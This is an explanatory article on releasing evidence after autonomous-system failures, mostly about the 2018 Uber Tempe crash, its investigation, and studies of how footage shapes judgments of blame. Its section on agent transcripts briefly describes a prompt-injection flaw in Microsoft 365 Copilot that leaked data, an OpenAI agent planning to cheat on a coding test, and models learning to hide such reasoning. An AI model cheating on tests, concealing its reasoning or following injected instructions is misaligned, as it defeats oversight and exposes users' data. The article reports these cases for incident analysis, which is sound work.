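# Public release of evidence after failures of autonomous systems

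## What evidence does a failure leave, and who can make it public?

When a self-driving car crashes or an AI agent does serious damage, the same video clip or log file can correct a false account or create one, depending largely on who selected it and what else the public can see at the time.

Incident evidence is the recordings, logs, transcripts and written reports that show what a system and the people around it did before, during and after a failure. A failure usually leaves a lot of it. Each test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 had eleven cameras for driving, three for monitoring the fleet, eight radars and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An AI agent (a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) can leave a text record of nearly everything it read and did. Some of this material becomes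 public within days, but some is never released.

### What each kind of evidence can show

**Outward-facing video** is the evidence most people will see, but it does not show what the driving software detected, because the software may also use radar and lidar. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She appears on the video only about 2 seconds before impact, but the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Video is also an unreliable guide to what a person in the driver's seat could have seen, because a camera at night can lose detail that an eye would keep.

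**Inward-facing video** shows the person who was supposed to be supervising. Investigators can time each glance away from the road, but they can't always tell what the person was looking at. In the Tempe car, the operator's phone lay below the camera's view. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on it, which the camera alone could not have established.

**Sensor and decision logs** come closest to showing why a system acted as it did, which camera footage alone leaves open. A sensor log holds the raw returns from radar, lidar and cameras. A decision log records how the software classified an object, where it expected the object to go, what it planned to do, and when. With both logs, an investigator can tell whether a car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but misclassified her, which matters because the two faults need different repairs.

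These logs have limits. Outsiders often need the maker's help to read them; at Tempe the NTSB asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and built its timeline from that. The timing of events can also be uncertain. A slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel. And a log records what the software did, but not why engineers built it that way. The log shows that Uber's system held back its brakes for one second after it recognised an emergency, but the reason, a worry about false alarms, came from the company.

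**Telemetry** is the data on speed, steering, braking and software state that a vehicle records or sends to its maker. It shows when a driver braked, but not what the driver saw or thought. Though narrow, it is good for checking other records. The control modules that Volvo had built into the Tempe car kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, but investigators used that data to confirm the vehicle movements in Uber's own log.

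The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports on two kinds of driving system, but the coverage is uneven. An automated driving system (ADS), as in a robotaxi, does the whole driving task within set conditions and usually records in detail. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise, and most cars that have it belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with weak telemetry may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A maker with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

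**Crash narratives** are the free-text accounts in those reports. They can describe a sequence of events that a table of speeds can't, but the company writes them, and it writes the first version early. It must file the report even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it. If the company later learns more, it must send an update, but it doesn't have to look for more information. NHTSA publishes the text as submitted, apart from redactions.

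Large numbers of reports can show patterns that are not visible in a single narrative. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an ADS had been engaged shortly beforehand. Analysts assigned each crash a type. Espeland made "no safety claims", which was prudent. Companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from these reports alone.

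**Voice recordings** capture speech, tone, alarms and background noise. A transcript keeps the words and their times but loses the tone, and whoever makes it has to decide what any indistinct words were. Neither shows what a pilot was looking at unless the pilot said so. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings but lets it publish transcripts.

**Agent transcripts** are step-by-step records of an AI agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a transcript can expose a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The hostile text appears among the inputs, and the agent's next steps show whether it changed course. Without the transcript, outsiders have to guess what happened. For example, EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could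 let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw but left out the material needed to determine whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's requests, or had told them apart and complied anyway.

The written reasoning in a transcript can suggest why an agent acted as it did, but it is the least reliable part of the transcript. Models often write out a plan before acting on it, and in one evaluation an OpenAI agent wrote out its strategy for cheating on a coding test. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. The record of which commands the agent ran and what they returned is more reliable.

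Even that record can be hard to assemble. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent incident unfolds over many steps and may involve several systems running at once, with delays and clocks that disagree. It also distinguishes using the evidence to reproduce the incident from using it to prove in a legal proceeding what happened. Reproducing the incident requires the same model version, settings and tools, while legal proof requires a record that a court can trust. A transcript pasted into a blog post may serve neither purpose.

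### Who holds the evidence and how it gets out

The company nearly always has the evidence first, and often it alone has the logs. Within the law, it also decides how long to keep them, and logs it has deleted can't be released. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also report that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act set a minimum retention period of six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly.

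Others hold parts of the evidence. Police have what they collect at the scene or seize later. Safety investigators and regulators have what companies hand over, and courts have what the parties file. A bystander with a phone may have the only outside footage of a crash, and can post it the same day without anyone's permission.

The routes to the public differ in speed and in how much context travels with the material:

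- **Police release** can come early, before anyone has analysed the software. An image of the Tempe car that KPBS (2019) ran carried the police department's credit.
- **A freedom-of-information request** reaches records that a government body holds, so a transcript that exists only on a company's servers is out of range. The NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* lists grounds for refusal that include a continuing investigation, internal drafts, trade secrets and private material such as photographs of injuries. A requester can appeal to the agency's managing director and then go to federal court.
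- **The NTSB's public docket** is the file of factual reports and exhibits for an investigation. The governing rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 845.31 Public docket*, has the agency open the file after the accident and add material as it becomes available. The file also holds the findings that companies and other participants propose, so a reader can compare the maker's preferred account with the exhibits.
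- **A trial exhibit** usually becomes public once a party shows it in open court. Many cases settle before that.
- **A company statement** can be quick and technically informed. It is also the usual vehicle for selective release, in which a party with an interest in how people understand the event publishes some of the evidence and keeps the rest.
- **A leak** gets past all of these controls, and often past the context too. Readers may have no way to check whether the file is complete.

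The statute in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation* allows the NTSB to disclose information related to a trade secret to protect health and safety, provided it first notifies those concerned and lets them comment.

### Safety investigations, defect investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits

A single crash can set off four proceedings, each of which wants the same logs for a different reason.

| Proceeding | Purpose | Means of getting evidence | What the public may see |
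|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | Find the probable cause and recommend changes | Entry, inspection, copying, subpoenas | Docket and final report |
| NHTSA defect investigation | Decide whether a safety defect warrants a recall | Crash reports, complaints, information requests to the maker | Investigation file, after redaction |
| Criminal investigation | Decide whether a person or company committed a crime | Interviews, search warrants | Often little until charges or trial |
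| Civil suit | Decide who owes compensation | Discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony | Filings and exhibits, unless a judge seals them |

The NTSB investigates individual events in depth and does not assign blame. It cannot fine a company or order a recall. NHTSA can require a recall and may go to court to enforce it. Its defect investigators look for a trend across vehicles. They aim to complete a preliminary evaluation in eight months and an engineering analysis in 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A log that is enough to fully explain one crash may be of little use to them in determining whether ten thousand other cars have the same fault.

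The NTSB brings the maker into the investigation to help it understand unfamiliar technology. A company's engineers may join the fact-finding under the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a form that participants sign, but they may not withhold anything relevant. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants may not take part. NTSB staff then do their own analysis. Under the 2010 text of the rules attached to the form, the NTSB's investigation has priority over other federal agencies' investigations of the same accident, but those agencies may still gather information if they do not interfere.

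Congress also barred litigants from using any part of the NTSB's final report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a suit for damages. They may use the investigators' factual reports, according to eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*. A family that sues can therefore use the NTSB's measurements but has to prove the cause on its own.

### Reporting and public release

Reporting means sending information about an incident to a regulator, an investigator or an exchange, which may keep it confidential. Public release means making the evidence available to anyone. News coverage tends to call both "disclosure".

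NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. NHTSA then posts the data for anyone to download, minus personal details and whatever the company has claimed as confidential business information. Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields, including the narrative, which describes how the crash happened. NHTSA can read a narrative claimed as confidential, but the public can't see it until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

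Similarly, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, developers of models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Publishing that information is a separate step. Conversely, companies sometimes publish long accounts of their own failures without giving any investigator the logs behind them.

### What release can help or harm

Three effects matter in judging a release of evidence. The first is public understanding, meaning whether people who see the evidence get a more accurate idea of what happened and why. A vivid clip can make them more certain of a less accurate account. The second is the quality of the investigation. Publication may bring in outside experts who catch a mistake, or it may distort witnesses' memories and make companies more cautious about what they hand over. The third is accountability, meaning that those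 responsible have to answer for the failure through a recall, prosecution, damages or a forced change in practice, and that outsiders can check whether they did.

These effects can conflict, as the NTSB's rule of silence shows. Participants in an investigation must leave public comment to the agency, and a breach is treated as a serious infraction, according to the standard opening statement in the agency's guidance for participants (NTSB, 2024). A company that talks to the press can lose its place in the investigation. The rule lets engineers share awkward or half-understood findings without reading them in the next day's news, and it keeps unverified claims from circulating under the investigation's name.

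A final report can take one to two years, according to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, and the manufacturer's engineers take part in the investigation but the victim's family does not. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, written by a lawyer for a US pilots' association, complains that pilots' families rarely see the wreckage before the NTSB and the manufacturer have examined it. Families may need that evidence to decide whether to sue the manufacturer.

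## What did the Tempe crash video show, and what did it leave out?

After most crashes, the public waits a long time for evidence. In Tempe, the police posted some of it after three days, and the rest came out over the next twenty months. People drew conclusions at every stage, so readers can see which ones lasted and what overturned the others.

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself around a set route, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, the only person in the car, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

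### The police chief's description

The public first heard about the car's footage from Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, who had watched it. On 19 March she told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a person or a computer was driving. She said Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Fortune (2018) and other outlets repeated the remarks. Moir thought Uber was probably not at fault, though she did not rule out charges against Vasquez. A day later she told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

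Jalopnik's *Video Shows Pedestrian In Fatal Uber Crash Stepped In Front Of Self-Driving* reported that, at that point, the police had no plans to publish the footage while they investigated. Readers had no way to test the official's conclusion, but some accepted it. Techdirt's *Tempe Police Chief Indicates The Uber Self-Driving Car Probably Isn't At Fault* predicted that the hand-wringing over the crash would soon look silly.

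Police had said the car was going 38 mph in a 35 mph zone. Jalopnik looked at a Google Maps image of the road and correctly suspected that the limit was 45. Outsiders could check the speed limit this way, but they couldn't check a claim about shadows in a video they hadn't seen.

### Twenty-two seconds of video

On Wednesday 21 March the police changed course and posted a clip on Twitter. It lasted 22 seconds and joined two camera views, both of which stopped just before the impact, according to The Verge Today.

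One camera faces the road, which looks almost black beyond the headlights. Herzberg's shoes appear first, then the wheels of her bicycle, about two seconds before the car reaches her. The other camera faces Vasquez. According to BTPM's *Police In Arizona Release Dashcam Video Of Fatal Crash Involving Self-Driving Car*, she looks down for four or five seconds, then looks up, startled, less than a second before the impact. In a statement issued with the clip, the police said they had not determined fault.

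The clip contained no sensor data and did not show what Vasquez was looking at. It covered only the end of the journey, so viewers could not tell how often she had looked away earlier. It also made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night in the days after the crash found visibility "considerably greater" than in the recording.

Viewers disagreed partly because they gave weight to different halves of the clip. The crash looks hard to avoid from the road view alone. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* remarked that Herzberg seemed to come from nowhere, which looked like an impossible situation for a driver. Many members of the public agreed. Lye covered the clip for a Malaysian motoring site in *Video of self-driving Uber car killing woman released*, and one reader commented that a human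 driver would also have crashed on such a dark road (31 likes, 3 dislikes). Another reader thought a human would have had a second or two to brake, and blamed Uber (4 likes, 20 dislikes). These comments show that some people still agreed with the police chief after watching the video, though a comment thread is not a survey.

The footage of the driver's seat led others to the opposite conclusion. Techdirt reversed itself on 22 March with an article headed *Uber's Video Shows The Arizona Crash Victim Probably Didn't Cause Crash* (2018). Streetsblog USA's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* pointed out that Herzberg had not darted out in front of the car and had already crossed most of the road when it hit her.

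Specialists were more interested in what the clip lacked. According to DW's *Police release video of self-driving car accident* (2018), Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University said that the cameras were probably useless in the dark but that the radar and lidar must have detected the pedestrian. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, noted that the road was open and nothing hid her from the sensors. Both correctly suspected a fault in Uber's system by combining the video with knowledge of how such cars work, which most viewers did not have.

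Some early press reports drew conclusions that the video did not support. Phoenix New Times wrote that Vasquez was "apparently texting" and that the car seemed to have completely failed to detect Herzberg. The Arizona Daily Star also took the lack of braking as a sign that the car had not "seen" her. Phone records later ruled out texting, and the car's logs showed that it had detected her.

### What outsiders did with the clip

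Within days, people were circulating other footage of Mill Avenue at night in which the road looked far brighter than in Uber's video. Phoenix New Times filmed the scene with a GoPro and compared the result with Uber's video. In Hot Air's *More questions about that deadly Uber crash in Arizona* (2018), a commentator who had compared such footage changed his or her mind and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg sooner. These comparisons were possible only because the police had published Uber's video. However, a GoPro has its own exposure settings and can make a street look brighter than it does to the eye, so the new footage gave good reason to doubt Uber's video but did not establish what a driver would have seen.

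At 10 p.m. on 22 March, the night after they posted the clip, the police tested how well a driver could have seen Herzberg. An officer dressed like her stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path while another officer drove the crash car towards the spot. The driver could see the figure at the edge of the road from 637 feet before the impact site. The driver had an easier task than Vasquez, going at only 5 mph and knowing someone would be there. Even so, NTSB investigators who attended agreed that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for Vasquez to have noticed her.

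Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, tested its standard software on the police video. Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2018), described in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* playing the video on a television monitor and feeding the software footage from a camera pointed at the screen. The software detected Herzberg and the bicycle about one second before impact. One module recognised their shapes, and another marked the part of the road that was no longer free. A third, which uses motion to separate solid objects from the road surface, also detected something, but with low confidence. Shashua attributed the low confidence to the poor picture and the lack of information that a real car would have had.

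The test is fairly convincing evidence that even a degraded image held enough information to detect Herzberg, but it is much weaker evidence about the crash. One second is too short to stop a car travelling at 44 mph, which would have needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking on that road, though it is long enough to slow the car a lot. By the time Mobileye's software detected Herzberg, Uber's had been tracking her for more than four seconds. Shashua took the video as a sign that detecting and classifying objects is hard. Uber's software did detect Herzberg but classified her wrongly, which Mobileye could not have known from the clip. Mobileye also had a product to sell, and Shashua argued in the same article that newcomers to the field lacked its experience.

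Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted Uber with a promise of light regulation, suspended its testing in the state on 26 March. He told the company that he had watched the video and found it "disturbing and alarming". His press aide gave broader reasons, including the need to review Uber's testing and technology as a whole. The day before the suspension, the New York Times had reported, citing company documents, that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between human interventions and had begun sending drivers out alone.

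Uber had already stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March, two days before the clip came out. After the governor's order, it could no longer restart in Arizona at will, and it closed its Tempe operation in May. But Arizona did not change its rules, so when the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, other companies could still test there as Uber had.

### What the later evidence added

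On 24 May 2018 the NTSB published its four-page *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which stated that the car's sensors had registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that it needed to brake hard. Uber told investigators that it did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to step in. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was also off. Two months earlier, a reader on the Malaysian site had suggested that Uber might have overridden it. Fortune (2018) led its coverage with the disabled braking.

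The preliminary report also had mistakes and gaps, a possibility investigators had warned of in its opening lines. They wrote that the videos showed Herzberg crossing a stretch "not directly illuminated by the roadway lighting", but in their final report they found the lighting sufficient. Vasquez had told them that she was monitoring the system's screen and had not used either of her phones until she called 911 after the crash. Investigators were still gathering information on the phones, so they reported her account without comment.

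Four weeks later, on 21 June, Tempe police released a 318-page file that contradicted her, along with photographs and body-camera video. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account played the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night, until 9:59 p.m., around the time of the crash, Claims Journal (2018) reported. Police found no calls or texts in the moments before the crash, according to ABC10. They also reviewed video of the entire drive, in which Vasquez looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and had her eyes off the road for nearly a third of the time that the car was moving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). The 22-second clip was too short to show this pattern, and a generous viewer could have thought she was just unlucky to glance down when she did.

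Detectives calculated that 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away, Phoenix New Times reported. They thought an attentive driver could have stopped 42 feet short of her. They considered the crash "entirely avoidable", although the police chief had called it unavoidable.

Neither the video nor the police file could explain the car's behaviour. That explanation came in early November 2019, when the NTSB opened its docket ahead of a public meeting. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the timeline:

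- **5.6 seconds before impact:** radar detected Herzberg and the software classed her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 seconds:** lidar registered an unknown object, which the software assumed was standing still.
- **4.2 to 2.7 seconds:** the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other".
- **2.6 seconds:** the label changed to "bicycle", and the software soon predicted that the bicycle would carry on along the next lane.
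- **1.5 seconds:** the label went back to unknown. The object was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it.
- **1.2 seconds:** the software recognised a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around.

The changes of label mattered because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a record of her last few positions would have shown that, but with each new label the software treated her as something that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have helped, because Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered such people and were trained to deal with them.

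The system began its one-second pause in braking, a precaution against false alarms, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also capped automatic braking at about 0.7 g, although police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the cap could not prevent a collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

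Volvo simulated how its factory braking system would have performed in 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British centre, restaged the crash on a track with a dummy, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply. Uber had turned the system off because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Uber's engineers solved both problems after the crash.

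The docket also showed how Uber had managed its test drivers. Fortune reported that the unit running the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach of its rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those reviews caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked footage of Vasquez before the crash. Reviewing video from her car's interior camera, which also recorded the most damaging half of the police clip, could have alerted Uber months earlier.

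In its final report, adopted on 19 November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. If she had been attentive, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The board found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

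| Release | What a reader could then believe |
|---|---|
| Chief's interviews, 19–20 March 2018 | Herzberg stepped out of the dark and no driver could have stopped |
| 22-second clip, 21 March 2018 | The operator was looking away, the road was very dark, and the car may not have detected Herzberg |
| NTSB preliminary report, 24 May 2018 | The car detected her about 6 seconds ahead but could not make an emergency stop by itself; the operator denied using her phone |
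| Police file, 21 June 2018 | The operator's phone was streaming a show, and an attentive driver could have stopped |
| NTSB docket, early November 2019 | The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and losing track of her path, and Uber had removed safeguards |
| NTSB final report, 19 November 2019 | The operator's distraction was the probable cause, and failings at Uber and in state oversight contributed |

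People who blamed the backup driver after watching the clip came closest to the board's probable cause. But they could not have learned from the clip why she was alone in the car, or that her employer rarely checked on operators.

### What happened to Uber and to Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no civil trial produced further evidence. The criminal case went first to the prosecutor in Maricopa County, who declared a conflict of interest and passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

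Polk left the question of Vasquez open and sent the case back. She thought the collision video probably did not depict events accurately, and she wanted an expert to determine what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. That summer, more than a year after the crash, police closed part of the street for a lighting test, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Police test lighting in probe of Uber self-driving crash* (2019). They found that the road was bright enough for a driver to see Herzberg long before the impact, according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019).

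A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, arguing that prosecutors had kept Uber's role from the jurors. In the motion, reported by Phoenix New Times, they argued that the jurors should have heard about the NTSB's concerns and about an Uber whistleblower who had described unsafe practices to a detective. The lawyers also denied that Vasquez had been looking at her phone just before the crash. The NTSB had inferred that she was looking at it, based on the Hulu records, the video of her looking down and data showing that she had not touched the system's tablet. The inference is strong, but no trial jury tested it because Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. She received three years of supervised probation.

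### Which effects came from the video

The clip weakened the chief's account. Techdirt changed its position within days, citing the video, and the police stressed on the day of the release that fault was still an open question. Without the clip, "unavoidable" would have remained the main official description of the crash until the preliminary report two months later. Specialists would still have asked about the radar and lidar, but nobody outside the investigation would have known that the operator was looking down. Mobileye's test and the comparisons with other footage also depended on the release.

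The governor cited the video as a reason for his order, but he also had to account for a death, a critical newspaper investigation and his own record of welcoming Uber. The video may have affected the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

Most of the other consequences would probably have followed without the video. Uber halted its tests before the clip was public. It redesigned its software and put a second person back in the car after internal and external reviews and meetings with the NTSB. Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's testing practices had significantly influenced it. The case against Vasquez rested on records that police obtained by warrant. Phoenix New Times expected the clip to hurt public confidence in self-driving cars. It may have, but the first killing of a pedestrian by such a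 car would have done that anyway. Headlines can't separate the effect of the clip from the effect of the death, so controlled experiments on how viewers judge footage are useful.

There is little sign that the early release of the video damaged the investigation. The logs, phone records and sight tests did not depend on anyone's memory, so publishing 22 seconds of video could not alter them. The video's misleading darkness did affect official work, including the NTSB's preliminary report and Polk's review, but it came from the recording itself, which investigators would have had whether or not it was released. The release also did not obviously breach the NTSB's rule of silence for participants, since the preliminary report lists Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department as parties to the investigation, but not the Tempe police.

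Police chief Moir's interviews were the greater risk. Bill Richardson, a retired detective from a nearby force, warned in the Arizona Republic of "command bias", in which a chief's stated view influences the officers working on a case. Rick Romley, a former county prosecutor, told Phoenix New Times that a lawyer might argue Moir had tried to prejudice the jury pool. Her detectives eventually contradicted her. Richardson thought his column might have helped by drawing extra scrutiny to their work, but the head of the officers' association said they would have followed the evidence regardless. Moir conceded that she perhaps should have worded her remark differently.

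The police could easily have limited the confusion. The night after they posted the clip, they drove the crash car down Mill Avenue and found that a person on the road was visible from far away. If they had added a sentence saying so to the original post, it would have reached many of the people who had watched Herzberg appear out of the dark. Instead, their findings on visibility came out with the police file three months later.

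## Does watching footage help people judge what went wrong?

Nobody can know how people would have judged the March 2018 Tempe crash without the video, but researchers can show different versions of one recording to different people and compare their judgments. In these experiments, viewers' judgments depend partly on factors unrelated to the event, such as camera position and playback speed. Most of the recordings show people, either police or criminals, so the results apply more directly to the person in the driver's seat than to the software.

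### One police chase, 1,350 viewers

In 2001 a police officer in Georgia, Timothy Scott, ended a high-speed chase by ramming Victor Harris's car. The crash paralysed Harris, who sued. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against him, largely because of video from the police cars. They thought no reasonable jury could believe his account after watching it. The Court put the video on its website, and Justice Scalia wrote that it was happy "to allow the videotape to speak for itself". Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

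Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed about six minutes of the footage to roughly 1,350 American adults recruited at random from an online panel. About three-quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified the ramming, and 74 percent thought he was more at fault than the police. Respondents were much more divided on whether the chase had been worth the risk to the public, and 45 percent thought it had not.

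White viewers agreed more strongly than Black viewers that the ramming was justified (averaging 4.55 and 3.51 on a six-point scale), and Republicans agreed more strongly than Democrats (4.82 and 4.07). These groups differed less over how dangerous Harris's driving was. Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated cognition, a tendency to interpret facts to suit the values of one's own group. The footage showed how Harris drove, but viewers had to decide for themselves whether the police should have chased him at all, and they drew on their existing views of the police.

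A statistical model that included viewers' race, income, politics and cultural outlook explained only about a tenth of the variation in their answers about the ramming. The viewers also answered alone, without the lawyers' arguments and group deliberation that could change a juror's mind.

Picture quality mattered here too. The Court's website showed the chase in black and white, with indistinct patches of light. In the colour version that Kahan and colleagues used, the patches were recognisable as road signs, roadside lights and the headlights of other cars. People who accepted the Court's invitation to judge for themselves therefore saw a poorer recording than the one in the case file.

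### Playback speed and camera position

The psychologists Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people surveillance footage of a robbery that ended in a shooting, at regular speed or in slow motion. Viewers rated how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before he fired, from 0 (almost none) to 100 (quite a lot). The average rating was 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*. Slow-motion viewers were also more likely to think he had acted intentionally.

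According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), the researchers used the individual answers to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve people. With regular-speed footage, 39 juries would have begun deliberating with every member ready to convict, compared with 150 with slow-motion footage. These figures illustrate the size of the effect but do not predict verdicts, because no real jury deliberated. Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees chose harsher penalties for high-impact tackles after watching them in slow motion.

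A crash video played in slow motion could mislead in the same way. Herzberg was visible for about two seconds in the police video, and a replay at quarter speed would give the viewer about eight seconds to think about what Vasquez should have done.

Camera position also affects how people judge intent and blame. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared footage from police body cameras and dashboard cameras. In the first of eight experiments, 250 people watched real incidents, including two shootings, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the officer had acted intentionally. The average was 5.10 for body cameras and 5.61 for dashboard cameras, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The gap in blame was larger, at 0.63 standard deviations.

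Viewers' ratings depended more on how much of the person they could see than on any tendency of body cameras to make them take the officer's side. Telling some viewers to imagine the officer's thoughts barely changed the ratings. In another experiment, 308 people watched simple deliberate acts, such as someone kicking over a bin. They rated intent at 6.40 when the camera showed the whole person, 4.97 when a body camera hid the wearer completely, and 6.46 when the body camera caught the wearer's arms or feet.

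This may help explain why the two halves of the Tempe clip left such different impressions. Only the interior view shows Vasquez's face. A glance away from the road is easy to notice and time, and it breaks a rule that every driver knows. The software's failures weren't visible, because the car kept driving as it would have on an empty road while the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history and withheld braking. This explanation is an extrapolation, because Turner and colleagues studied judgments of intent, and Vasquez's fault was inattention.

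They also tested whether video changes the judgments of people who already have a written account. They gave 203 Illinois residents eligible for jury duty a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Some also watched dashboard or body-camera footage. Of those who had only the report, 76 percent would have indicted the officer for battery, compared with 69 percent of those who also saw the dashboard footage and 53 percent of those who also saw the body-camera footage. Yet people who saw either video rated the officer's actions as more intentional than people who only read the report did. The researchers had not expected this and suspect that those who only read the report had imagined a different scene.

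Nobody had established what the officer intended, so the experiment can't show which group judged most accurately. The studies of other police videos have the same limitation. All of these studies are good evidence that the form of a recording changes people's judgments, but only weak evidence on whether watching it makes those judgments more accurate.

### Knowing how the clip ends

Unlike Vasquez, almost everyone who watched the Tempe clip knew that a pedestrian was about to appear. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened, could make a crash look easier to avoid than it was.

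*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* gives an idea of the size of hindsight bias, though for outcomes in general rather than accidents. People who knew the outcome put its chance at 59 percent on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they did not know the outcome, their estimate fell to 49 percent. That suggests people can correct for what they know when prompted, although *Postdiction*, a review that covers hindsight bias, describes it as hard to correct.

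The severity of the outcome may matter less, at least for judgments of intent. In one of the police-video experiments, Turner and colleagues told some of their 260 participants that broken glass had injured a baby and that a man shot by police was an innocent father of two. These participants rated intent about the same as the others did. But all the participants saw the officer break the window and fire, so the experiment did not test whether knowing the outcome made it seem foreseeable.

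A better test would keep the events the same and change only the ending. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, used this design with doctors, who reviewed a written case that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Researchers could do the same with driving footage by stopping it early and telling some viewers that the car hit someone and others that it stopped in time. In Tempe, hindsight would have made the crash look more avoidable and the dark footage made it look less avoidable, so the public reaction alone can't show which influence was stronger.

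### Blaming the driver or the car

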